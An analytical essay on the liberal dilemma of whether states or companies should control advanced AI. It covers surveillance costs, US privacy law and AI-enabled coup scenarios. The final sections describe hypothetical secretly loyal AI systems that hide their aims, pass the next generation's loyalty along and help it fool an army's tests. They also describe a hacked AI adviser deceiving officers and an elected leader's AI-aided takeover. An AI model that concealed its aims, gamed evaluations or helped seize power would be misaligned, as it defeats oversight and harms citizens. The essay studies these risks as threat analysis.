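# State Power, Corporate Power and Advanced AI: The Liberal Dilemma over Who Controls It

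## What liberals fear from the state, and the dilemma AI creates

The liberal dilemma over advanced AI is a problem about who can safely hold it. If anyone can have the strongest systems, some people will probably use them to do great harm. If only a few companies may have them, then a government that wants the systems for itself has only a few companies to deal with. Both outcomes trouble liberals, in the sense that political philosophers give the word: people who hold that individuals have rights that limit what any government, including an elected one, may do to them. (US party politics uses the word differently.)

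Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of developers build these systems, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at such work.

Power is concentrated when one person or small group can impose decisions that others cannot resist or reverse. The inability to resist or reverse them matters most. A government that raises taxes imposes a decision on people who dislike it, but voters can remove the government and a court may strike down the tax. A check is anything that can stop or punish an abuse of power, including elections, courts and practical obstacles such as a shortage of police officers.

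Liberals have several largely overlapping accounts of why unchecked power is bad. The accounts differ on whether a powerful government does any harm while it isn't abusing its power, which affects how bad government control of advanced AI looks.

### Madison: a government that controls itself

In early 1788, New York newspapers published *The Federalist 51* as part of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify their proposed Constitution. Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to James Madison as its author. Madison argued that because people are not angels, a government must first be able to control the governed, and then something must "oblige it to controul itself". He saw elections as the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that a constitution also needed "auxiliary precautions".

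Those precautions rely on self-interest. Madison argued that members of each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Each branch needs legal powers to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use those powers. Officials who enjoy the importance of their office will defend it. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Because the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, he wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways. The American system also divides power between the states and the national government, and then again within each, which Madison called a "double security".

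Madison feared oppression by majorities as well as by rulers. In a republic, one part of society can oppress another by winning votes. A ruler who does not answer to the majority, such as a hereditary king, might protect the minority, but Madison thought this remedy precarious because the king could also side with the majority or oppress everyone. He preferred a large society with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would seldom form.

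All of this depends on many separate people and groups each having some power of their own. If one office can get its way without the cooperation of the rest, the design weakens, even if the constitution stays the same.

### Shklar: cruelty comes first

The "liberalism of fear" developed by Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, starts from the victims of power. She thought that the basic units of politics were "the weak and the powerful", and that liberals should begin with damage control. Her view is deliberately less hopeful than other kinds of liberalism. John Locke's liberalism of natural rights depends on citizens who will stand up for what they are owed, and John Stuart Mill hoped that people would develop their characters and knowledge in a free society. *Complacent and Conservative?* (Hall, 2023) reconstructs and defends Shklar's view.

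Shklar's theory has a supreme evil, cruelty and the fear it inspires, but no supreme good. By cruelty she meant the strong deliberately inflicting pain on the weak, physical first and emotional second, to achieve some end. In an earlier essay, available from the magazine Dissent, she contrasted putting cruelty first with an older religious ranking, in which sin is an offence against God and pride is the worst sin. People who put cruelty first judge a wrong by what it does to the victim.

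Shklar held that although many private people are cruel, the fear that makes people unfree comes overwhelmingly from governments, which have the soldiers, the police and the prisons. As Hall explains, she accepted that every government uses some fear to keep the peace. She wanted to prevent force that is arbitrary, unexpected, unnecessary or unlicensed, not to abolish coercion. The poor and the weak usually suffer most from such force, but the gap between rulers and ruled gives everyone some reason to be afraid. Her remedies resemble Madison's. She wanted societies to keep dividing and subdividing political power, and to maintain voluntary associations that can check powerful bodies inside or outside the state. She also wanted officials to coerce people only through settled legal procedures and in proportion to the threat.

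The historians Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester object that this is a stifling, minimal politics that settles for avoiding the horrors of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union and gives up on equality. Hall replies that existing institutions look bad in many ways from the position of the weak, so the theory hardly defends the way things are. That seems right as a reading of Shklar, but some of the objection still holds for AI. Someone who begins with what to avoid will see the danger of a government using AI for cheap surveillance sooner than the benefit of it using AI to decide a disability claim in a day instead of a year.

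### Pettit: the doorkeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a government with enormous power over its citizens may have taken their freedom even if it treats them well. He belongs to what he calls the republican tradition, a name that refers to ancient Rome and the English and American revolutions.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree when something prevents the option that the person prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin's own account requires every option to be an open door, including doors the person doesn't want to use, and counts a choice as unfree when other people interfere with any of them. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors at will, so that anyone who walks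 through does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit says that the doorkeeper has "standby" control, and that the choice is unfree even if no door ever closes.

Freedom on this account is non-domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an older definition of Pettit's, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that

- it has the capacity to interfere,
- with impunity and at will,
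- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

The first condition requires only the capacity to interfere, so even a kind master dominates his slave. The second excludes accountable power. A police officer can interfere with almost anyone, but not with impunity if a court will punish interference without cause. Domination also comes in degrees, which matters here because AI might change the degree greatly.

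Pettit wants the state to protect people from private domination by employers, churches, corporations and others. But any state strong enough to do that is probably strong enough to dominate people itself. He concludes that citizens must share control over the state, not that it should be weak. They would do so through elections, through limits on officials such as the rule of law and entrenched rights, and through information about what the government does and courts, media and streets in which to contest it. His test for success is whether someone who loses out from a law can put the loss down to tough luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will.

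Hamilton applies the theory to technology companies. The algorithms that pick advertisements and social media posts give the companies power over what users see and, to some extent, think, and users have almost no way to hold the companies to account. So on this view, private control of AI does not protect people from domination. However, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, suggest that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm, because otherwise it would just carry out its creators' wishes.

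Not everyone accepts that unused power makes people unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, defend the view that freedom is non-interference. On that view, one can argue that a doorkeeper matters only because he might shut the door, so what counts is how likely he is to do so. A government that could commandeer the country's most powerful AI but almost certainly won't would then have barely reduced its citizens' freedom. For Pettit, they lose freedom as soon as the government could do it with impunity.

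### The narrow corridor

Madison, Shklar and Pettit wrote mainly about how to restrain a state that already works. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give as much attention to places where the state doesn't work. They try to explain why some societies become free and stay free.

Slides by Acemoglu on the website of the World Bank draw the idea as a chart, with the power of society along one axis and the power of the state along the other. "Society" here means everyone outside the elite. Its power lies in norms against hierarchy and in the ability to organise from below. The power of the state covers both what its institutions can get done and how far the elites who run them can dominate everyone else. Three regions follow:

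| Region | Balance | Acemoglu's example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Leviathan | Society's norms keep a state from forming | The Tiv, a people of West Africa |
| Despotic Leviathan | The state overpowers society | China |
| Shackled Leviathan | Each is strong enough to restrain the other | The United States and Britain |

Hobbes called the state Leviathan. The shackled Leviathan stays in the corridor between a state too weak to protect people's rights and one too powerful to restrain. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, says that people need a state to stop them from infringing one another's rights, but that once the state has the power to do so, it becomes the main infringer.

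Inside the corridor, a shackled state can grow more capable while society grows better at restraining it, and each pushes the other on. A stronger state is therefore not in itself a step towards despotism. The danger comes when the state grows stronger and society does not keep up, because, as Acemoglu told MIT News, a despotic state becomes more self-reinforcing the longer it exists. The book gives China as an example. In the old city-states, a political adviser could write that the people were masters of the gods. By the fourth century BCE, the reformer Shang Yang was helping to build the much stronger state that became the Qin empire, and on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, society has mostly remained weaker than the state ever since.

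With only two axes, the chart is crude. Acemoglu and Robinson need a further category, the "Paper Leviathan", for many states in Latin America and Africa. The chart also does not show how close a particular country is to an edge. It is more useful for naming the two dangers than for forecasting either.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor model to AGI, which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults at many kinds of cognitive work. They see liberal institutions as an equilibrium that depends on current technology and is not guaranteed to last. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state with AGI could watch and control people more than was ever possible before, which would move the country towards the despotic Leviathan. Or AGI could spread quickly to companies, groups and individuals,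 who would become hard to govern and have less reason to treat the state as legitimate, which would move the country towards the absent Leviathan.

They trace the change through three channels. Inside agencies, software takes over decisions that used to rest on an official's discretion, such as whether to open an investigation. Agencies then reorganise around the software. The ways citizens tell a government what they want, and punish it when they don't get it, also change. The proposed remedies include privacy-enhancing technology and institutions that maintain meaningful human oversight.

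The paper argues from public administration theory and progress in AI, so it shows how these things could happen but not how soon. One of its examples gives a reason to expect delay. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that adopted a system for detecting tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. Governments may be slow to turn AI into power for similar reasons. Such delays are a nuisance in a tax office, but they would protect people from a secret police. This protection is fragile, because a better-organised department would have fixed the problem.

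### The dilemma, step by step

The corridor has an awkward feature when the thing that moves a country along it is a single technology. Holding AI back from the public guards against the absent Leviathan, and may feed the despotic one. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. **Powerful AI gives whoever holds it power over other people.** This is an empirical claim, and largely a forecast. The size of the effect depends on how far the holder's AI outclasses everyone else's, perhaps more than on how good it is in absolute terms.
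2. **Free release puts dangerous abilities in everyone's hands.** Also empirical. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. How bad this is depends on whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders do.
3. **So access should stay with a few vetted companies.** The "should" makes this a value judgement. It ranks the danger from many weak hands above the danger from a few strong ones.
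4. **A few companies are a few points through which a government can take control.** Empirical again, and the answer will vary with a country's laws and courts. The means run from contracts and informal pressure to outright ownership.
5. **So the restriction may concentrate power in the state after all.** As a prediction this is empirical. Treating it as a reason against the restriction is a value judgement, and people who agree on every fact could still split over it.

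One of several possible objections to the argument is that step 3 may describe a choice nobody really gets to make. Training frontier AI takes vast amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The research group Epoch, whose analysis Bullock and colleagues summarise, thinks further scaling could draw in hundreds of billions in investment, which few organisations could afford. If only a handful of companies would build frontier AI anyway, restriction adds less to the concentration of power than the argument suggests. It still adds something, because it closes off a cheaper route for everyone else, which is to obtain a model that one company has already paid for.

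The move from step 4 to step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because a government that can take control of a company might choose not to, and might be challenged in court if it tried. The philosophical disagreement matters again here: the non-interference view needs an estimate of how likely abuse is to reach step 5, while for Pettit step 4 is already a problem unless citizens have real control over the government.

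Yet liberals can't simply do away with step 4. A government that couldn't act against the companies with the country's most powerful technology would fail at the first of Madison's two tasks and leave people exposed to the private domination that Hamilton describes. The power a state needs to protect people from an AI company is more or less the power that lets it take the company over, so the problem is a dilemma rather than a policy mistake that could be corrected.

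### Two things called "democratic" AI

It is tempting to answer that AI should be under democratic control. The trouble is that people use "democratic" for two quite different arrangements.

AI can be democratic in two senses. An elected government can control what the systems do, or a great many individuals can have capable AI of their own, which people often call "democratising" AI. Either can exist without the other. An elected government could keep every frontier system in a single ministry, and an autocrat could, at least for a while, let citizens run whatever models they liked.

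They also fail in different ways. If one superintelligence does whatever most voters want, everyone has a say in it, but people in the minority have no means of resisting it. This is Madison's worry about majorities, but his remedy may not work here, because a multitude of interests protects people only while those interests keep some power of their own. Wide possession of AI systems leaves people with that power, but gives them no vote on how their neighbours use theirs. If enough neighbours do terrible things, the result is the absent Leviathan.

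There are roughly two main responses to the dilemma. One is to spread AI so that no government or company is far ahead of everyone else. Some versions would do this one modest improvement at a time. The other is to accept that a few companies will hold the strongest systems and that governments will oversee them, and to try to limit what the overseers can do.

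## How AI makes watching and punishing individuals cheap

The dilemma starts from the claim that AI gives whoever holds it power over other people. A government already has police, courts and prisons, but it has never had enough staff to watch everyone. That shortage has protected people even where the law didn't. AI could end the shortage, at least for the work of looking at information and deciding what to do about it.

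### From data to punishment

A government that wants to punish people for what they say or do has to collect information, link it to a particular person, read it, choose whom to act against, and then act. The need for human labour used to limit every step, some more than others.

Collecting information about a suspect once meant sending someone to follow them or listen to their phone line. Phones, cameras and card payments had taken over most of that work before modern AI arrived. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court described a Google service called Location History, which over 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position every two minutes or so, to within 20 metres, and could identify which floor of a building the phone was on. AI adds less to collection than it does elsewhere. It mainly makes speech and video searchable by computer, so it becomes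 worth keeping recordings that nobody had time to play back.

Clerks once had to establish that a number plate, a tax return, a face on a camera and a social media account under a nickname all belonged to one person, often by comparing records from agencies that spelled the name differently. Ordinary software has long matched tidy records, and language models can also match messy ones, for instance by detecting that two anonymous accounts share a writing style and complain about the same landlord.

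The need for people to read messages was probably the tightest limit on surveillance. Keyword searches have been easy to run for decades, but a search for "bomb" also returns messages from novelists and from people calling a film a failure. A language model can answer questions such as "is this person trying to organise a strike?" from messages full of slang and sarcasm, in most written languages.

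Officials tend to choose targets that are easy to deal with. Bullock and colleagues give an example from American tax audits. People who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, face a high audit rate, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rules-based program to process, while those of high earners are too complicated. A more capable system could handle both, which Bullock and colleagues reasonably count as a gain for fairness, but complicated finances would then no longer protect anyone from scrutiny.

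Enforcement still requires people to make arrests, at least until machines can replace police officers. But a government can freeze a bank account or cancel a visa electronically, and AI can draft the notice and process the appeal.

These steps depend on one another, so making one easier may achieve little while the next remains hard. The tax department had this problem, because it had a good list of fraudulent firms but no process for acting on it. The worrying case is a government that had everything it needed except enough capacity to read the material.

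### What it would cost to read everything

At 2025 prices, an AI model could read all the messages, emails, posts and transcribed conversation of every adult in a country a little smaller than the United States for roughly $120 million a year. Suppose the country has 250 million adults who each produce 10,000 words a day, or 2.5 trillion words in total. AI companies charge by the token, a unit somewhat shorter than an average English word, so this comes to about 3.3 trillion tokens. In 2025 both Google and OpenAI sold access to a small model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano) at $0.10 per million tokens of input. Reading everything at that price would cost about $325,000 a day. Having the model also write a 50-token note on every adult every day would add $5,000 a day, at the $0.40 per million tokens that both companies charged for output.

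A much better model at $3 per million tokens would cost nearly $10 million a day, or about $3.6 billion a year. By comparison, the United States requested over $100 billion for intelligence in its 2025 budget.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read one adult's daily output. That speed is close to the average of 238 that the psychologist Marc Brysbaert found in a 2019 review of reading studies. A reader on an eight-hour shift could get through 12 adults' output, so the government would need about 21 million readers, all working every day. Paying them the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would cost $1.2 billion a day, about 3,700 times the cost of the small model.

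The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual example of mass surveillance by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants. If all the full-time staff had done nothing but read at this pace, they would have covered about 7% of the population.

The example assumes that the government has the words, but 10,000 a day is closer to what people say aloud than to what they type, and most speech never reaches a database. It also ignores the hardware and the cost of storing and moving the data. Processing 3.3 trillion tokens a day takes a great many chips, although it is under a tenth of the volume Google said it was processing in October 2025. A government without data centres on that scale would need a company to do the work, and the company could refuse.

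The system would also flag innocent people. If one adult in 100,000 is planning serious violence, that makes 2,500 people. If the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else, it will flag 2,250 plotters and about 250,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the people on the list will be innocent. A second reading could shorten the list, and even a model that costs $10 per million tokens could reread everything the flagged people wrote for about $33,000 a day. But that would only correct careless reading. A person who means a threat and a person who is joking can write the same sentence, and someone would have to investigate to tell them apart.

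How much this inaccuracy matters depends on what the government wants. A police force that has to prove its cases in court can't do much with a list that is 99% wrong. But a government that wants people to watch what they say might not mind, since a police visit frightens the neighbours even when the person visited is innocent. An inaccurate system would create a lot of the fear of arbitrary force that Shklar most wanted to prevent.

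### Legibility and perfect enforcement

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far a state can see and measure the society it governs. Registers of births and standard financial reports make a society more legible. Governments need some legibility because they can only regulate what they can measure. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make societies much more legible by letting states analyse data in real time and predict what individuals will do.

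When monitoring becomes cheaper, the state does more of it. It can watch things it didn't watch before and enforce existing rules more strictly. The extreme case is perfect enforcement, where the state punishes every breach of a rule, including the minor ones that officials used to let go.

Bullock and colleagues give the example of a 2022 recall of Tesla cars. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty. This is illegal, but police rarely enforce the rule, which mainly gives them discretion to deal with bad cases. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software also rolled through stop signs, and the US road safety regulator had the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues write that the software picked up the habit by training on human driving, but this is probably wrong, because the regulator's recall notice describes the rolling stop as a feature with set conditions,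 such as a speed limit and no pedestrians nearby. The example still supports their point about enforcement, perhaps even more strongly. Stopping human drivers from doing this would take an officer at every junction, whereas the regulator dealt with a single company, which switched the behaviour off in over 50,000 vehicles with a software update.

Perfect enforcement could stop officers from using their discretion against people they dislike. It could also give legislators a reason to fix bad rules, since the rules would bind them too. Bullock and colleagues suggest that automation could expose outdated laws and prompt reform. That seems plausible for stop signs, but less so for a law that burdens only an unpopular minority, the kind Madison feared majorities would pass. Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the messaging app Signal, objected to perfect enforcement in a 2013 essay because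 people often change a law after seeing others break it harmlessly. Few American states would have accepted same-sex marriage if the police had caught everyone who broke the old laws against gay sex.

A government might also see everything and punish selectively. If the law is so broad that most people break some part of it, complete records let officials charge almost anyone who annoys them. This power is close to the standby control of Pettit's doorkeeper, even if officials never bring the charges.

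### The gap in US law

The state's ability to use AI this way depends partly on whether the law lets it have the data. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people give up this protection for information they hand to a business, such as their bank records and the phone numbers they dial, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The exception looked modest at the time, but phones now send businesses so much information about a person's life that a broad reading of the doctrine would leave little for the Amendment to protect.

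The U.S. Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it decided that police need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. It left shorter periods open, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*. In *Chatrie*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Court held that obtaining even a short stretch of location data is a search, and that people don't lose their privacy by doing ordinary things with their phones. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were near a place at a given time, and Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid.

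The majority quoted an older case on the Amendment's purpose, "to place obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance". It also worried that location databases let police reconstruct anyone's movements with almost no effort. So the Court has recognised, at least for location data, that the effort needed to track people used to protect them from surveillance.

But both cases were about data that the government compelled a company to hand over. Data brokers collect location and browsing records from apps and advertisers and sell them, including to the government. Neither ruling settled whether the government needs a warrant to buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. *Surveillance for Sale*, from Criminal Legal News, observes that access then depends on an agency's budget rather than on probable cause. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress in March 2026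 that the bureau buys location data, and said that the practice was lawful and had produced valuable intelligence, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations* (2026). Biometric Update's *Congress moves to tighten oversight of commercial data in intelligence operations* reports that a broker owned by the airlines sold the government more than five billion ticket records.

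Five billion ticket records are of limited use to an agency that has to pay people to look through them. AI makes bulk data worth buying, so the gap in existing law matters more than it did a few years ago. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic took a similar view of the law when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

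A second legal fight concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. These include messages they exchange with Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a special court approved in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification lasts until 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites official figures of almost 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and 7,413 FBI searches for Americans' data, down from 119,383 in 2022. The FBI has internal approval procedures for these searches, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. The fall in searches suggests that even internal rules can restrain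 officials, though the figures don't show how much of the fall the rules caused.

Several bills from 2026 would close both gaps. The Washington Times (2026) compares them:

- The SAFE Act, from the Republican senator Mike Lee and the Democrat Richard Durbin, would require a court order before officials read Americans' messages found in a Section 702 search, though not before they run the search. It would also close the data broker loophole.
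- A broader bill from Lee and the Democrat Ron Wyden would add warrants for location data, web browsing, chatbot records and data from cars. Rep. Lofgren's office, which supports the House version, says that it would renew Section 702 for four years and ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers.

In May, the House Appropriations Committee added a ban on such purchases to a funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). In November, however, 27 groups were still asking Congress to close the loophole. By then the debate had moved to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach a renewal to that bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably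 reform the programme, took its seats. Congress had still not decided in mid-November whether to include it.

Even the strongest of these proposals would leave out most of the world's population. The warrant rules protect Americans, so a German or an Indian who uses an American email service would get no protection from them. For liberals who think individuals have rights regardless of nationality, this is a flaw in the proposed reform as well as in existing law.

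### What governments have done so far

China offers the best statistical evidence that AI surveillance helps a government control its people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered records of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and used a database of news reports to identify over 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

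It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that buy a lot of surveillance may be the ones that expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside local governments' control. Weather that suited protest led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in areas that hadn't. The researchers also found that firms that won government contracts produced about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression may therefore improve AI, which would make repression easier.

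The study is careful, but it can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of what came with it, such as the cameras and perhaps more active policing. Its count of protests is based on news reports, so it will also miss protests that censors kept out of the news. The study covers only systems that recognise faces, and nobody has comparable evidence for models that read what people write.

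The record from democracies is more mixed and consists mainly of individual cases. London's Metropolitan Police reported that from September 2024 to September 2025 its live facial-recognition cameras scanned over three million faces and led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. That error rate is far lower than in the example above. One reason is that the cameras check whether a face matches one on a list, which is much easier than judging whether a stranger is dangerous. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, though ten is a small number to draw conclusions from.

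American agencies have used AI for later steps in the chain from watching people to punishing them. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. In January 2026, the technology site 404 Media described an app that the software company Palantir had built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The app maps possible deportation targets, shows a dossier on each person, and scores how likely their address is to be current. The visa programme connects reading posts to punishment, while the app links information about each person and helps select targets. Neither report gave an error rate like the one London's police publish, so outsiders can't judge how often the systems pick the wrong person.

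Hungary shows that a government can have the technology to identify people and still not punish them. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. In June a crowd of, by most estimates, over 100,000 people marched through Budapest anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part. Software could probably have identified many of the marchers, but the government seems to have judged that fining so many people would do it too much political damage, an example of the power of society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense.

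### Hiding, encrypting and auditing

Citizens could also use AI to resist surveillance. Bullock and colleagues foresee a "legibility arms race", in which people use AI to build financial arrangements, ways of communicating and false identities that officials can't see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their users would also generate so much activity that any one person's would be hard to pick out. Bullock and colleagues put more weight on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data without decrypting it. With these, a tax office could check a total without seeing each purchase.

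Privacy technology has already blocked one form of surveillance. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the U.S. Supreme Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. The change took effect without a court order, almost a year before *Chatrie*. End-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, similarly protects the content of messages. When Signal received a subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the dates when an account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

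This protection is real, and it undermines the main assumption in the cost example, that the government has the words. But most services keep more data than Signal does, and encryption usually leaves metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, which is often enough to find the organiser of a protest. Encryption also doesn't stop cameras from identifying faces in the street or reading number plates. Google's change didn't affect data brokers, and *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that federal agencies buy location data from the advertising industry to run much the same searches without a warrant. Google, rather than its users, decided to make the change, and it could reverse that decision or a government could force it to.

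The government also seems to have an advantage over people who try to avoid surveillance. A person who wants to stay hidden has to be careful for years, on every device, and needs friends who are just as careful, because the government needs only one mistake to find them. It can also store today's data until it has a model good enough to make sense of it. If only a few people hide, hiding draws attention. Encryption that a popular app turns on for everyone avoids this problem, so default settings probably protect more people than any tool that individuals install themselves.

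Language models can help citizens audit officials by going through contracts, court filings and spending records that no newspaper could afford to have people read. They lower the cost of reading for a small newsroom as much as for a ministry. But a government can compel or buy information about its citizens, whereas citizens mostly see what the government chooses to publish or what a court makes it release. The order that keeps Section 702 collection going, for example, is secret, so neither a journalist nor a journalist's AI can check what it permits. AI therefore adds most to the power of whichever side already has the documents, which for now is usually the state. Stronger disclosure laws would change this, and AI would make each new disclosure more useful than it used to be.

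## How AI reduces a ruler's need for other people

A government that can watch everyone still needs people to make arrests, run ministries, fight wars and pay for it all. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. In a passage that Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces, she allowed that robot soldiers might create an exception by permitting "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

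A ruler's need for other people's cooperation is a check on power, and unlike courts and elections, it also works in dictatorships. AI could weaken this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order and the citizens whose work and taxes fund the state.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A coup is hard to organise because so many people have to go along with it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A plot that needs only ten people would stay secret about nine times in ten. Real soldiers watch what the others do, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning. A coup can therefore succeed if it looks as if it already has, but someone still has to persuade the first few units.

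Officials can refuse in quieter ways, such as delaying, asking for the order in writing, applying a harsh rule leniently or talking to a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human involvement keeps even autocratic states somewhat responsive to what people want. A government can't treat its police and army, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does.

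A workforce of AI systems would behave differently from a human one, because copies of one model mostly make the same decision. If one copy would obey an illegal order, nearly all would. But an army of robots that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than human soldiers. Much therefore depends on how the developers train the model and who instructs them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of how people could use AI to seize power. It covers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

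The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Presidents and generals have real authority, so it seems natural that a government's AI should follow their instructions. The developers would presumably also train it to follow the law, but a leader's instructions can conflict with the law, and it's hard to say in advance what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis where the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. In a war or a pandemic, few people would have time to argue about what the AI should do.

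The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Training a model to hide its aims takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice at present. Forethought worries about a company whose AI systems do most of its research. Its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to the next, until an army bought one. The army's own tests might come too late, because the systems that built the product would already be trying to help it pass. Methods for detecting hidden aims will also improve, so nobody knows whether concealment or detection will be ahead.

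The third is exclusive access to superhuman abilities, which could be dangerous even if the government and the army use little AI. A few people whose AI is far better at hacking and strategy than anyone else's could break into military systems or secretly design new weapons. Forethought expects companies to withhold their most dangerous systems from the public, and perhaps from most of their own staff, for good safety reasons. A chief executive or head of state might still demand access. Restricting AI to a few vetted companies, the third step of the liberal dilemma, could therefore create this risk even if the government never interferes with those companies.

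Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A head of state can more easily demand that AI systems be openly loyal to him, because he can claim to be entitled to their loyalty, while a company leader can more easily arrange for them to be secretly loyal.

### A military coup

A coup that combines several of Forethought's scenarios might go as follows. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the army buys robots that can replace infantry. The army's commander wants the robots to obey him, and few people object, because soldiers are supposed to obey their commander. The developers also train the robots to follow the law. Nobody settles which the robots should follow when the law and the commander's orders conflict, because the lawyers can't agree on the hard cases and the army is in a hurry.

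For some years this makes no difference. Then the commander decides that the civilian government is about to lose a war. His staff use AI to help draft a legal justification for emergency rule that the robots accept, and he orders them to occupy the legislature and the main ministries. He doesn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. The human units wait to see what happens, and by the next morning the coup appears to have succeeded.

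In the past, strikes and mass disobedience might have brought down a ruler. But AI systems can keep power stations and tax offices running without their staff. He can later use AI to replace the officers who helped him, so even his allies lose their power over him.

The decisive mistake in this story is leaving the training question unsettled, which would have looked like a technicality at the time. Forethought's proposed remedies include a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to carry out a coup.

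In another scenario, which involves no robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. A few plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Human soldiers could still refuse, but each would believe that nobody else would.

### A takeover by an elected leader

An elected leader might never need troops to take more power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have become rarer. People who study democracy now worry more about backsliding, in which a leader removes the checks on his power one at a time from inside the system.

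In the AI version, a popular president moves all frontier AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and gets personal access to the agency's best systems. He announces that AI will take over much of the civil service to save money. The systems put his directives first and do only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the newspapers complain, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

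The government now has enough staff to use all its existing legal powers. It audits and prosecutes the ruler's opponents, who have usually broken some rule, and leaves his friends alone. AI systems plan his campaigns and find gaps in the constitution, and his party wins large majorities. His own side carries out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country, and uses it to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and nobody can stop him.

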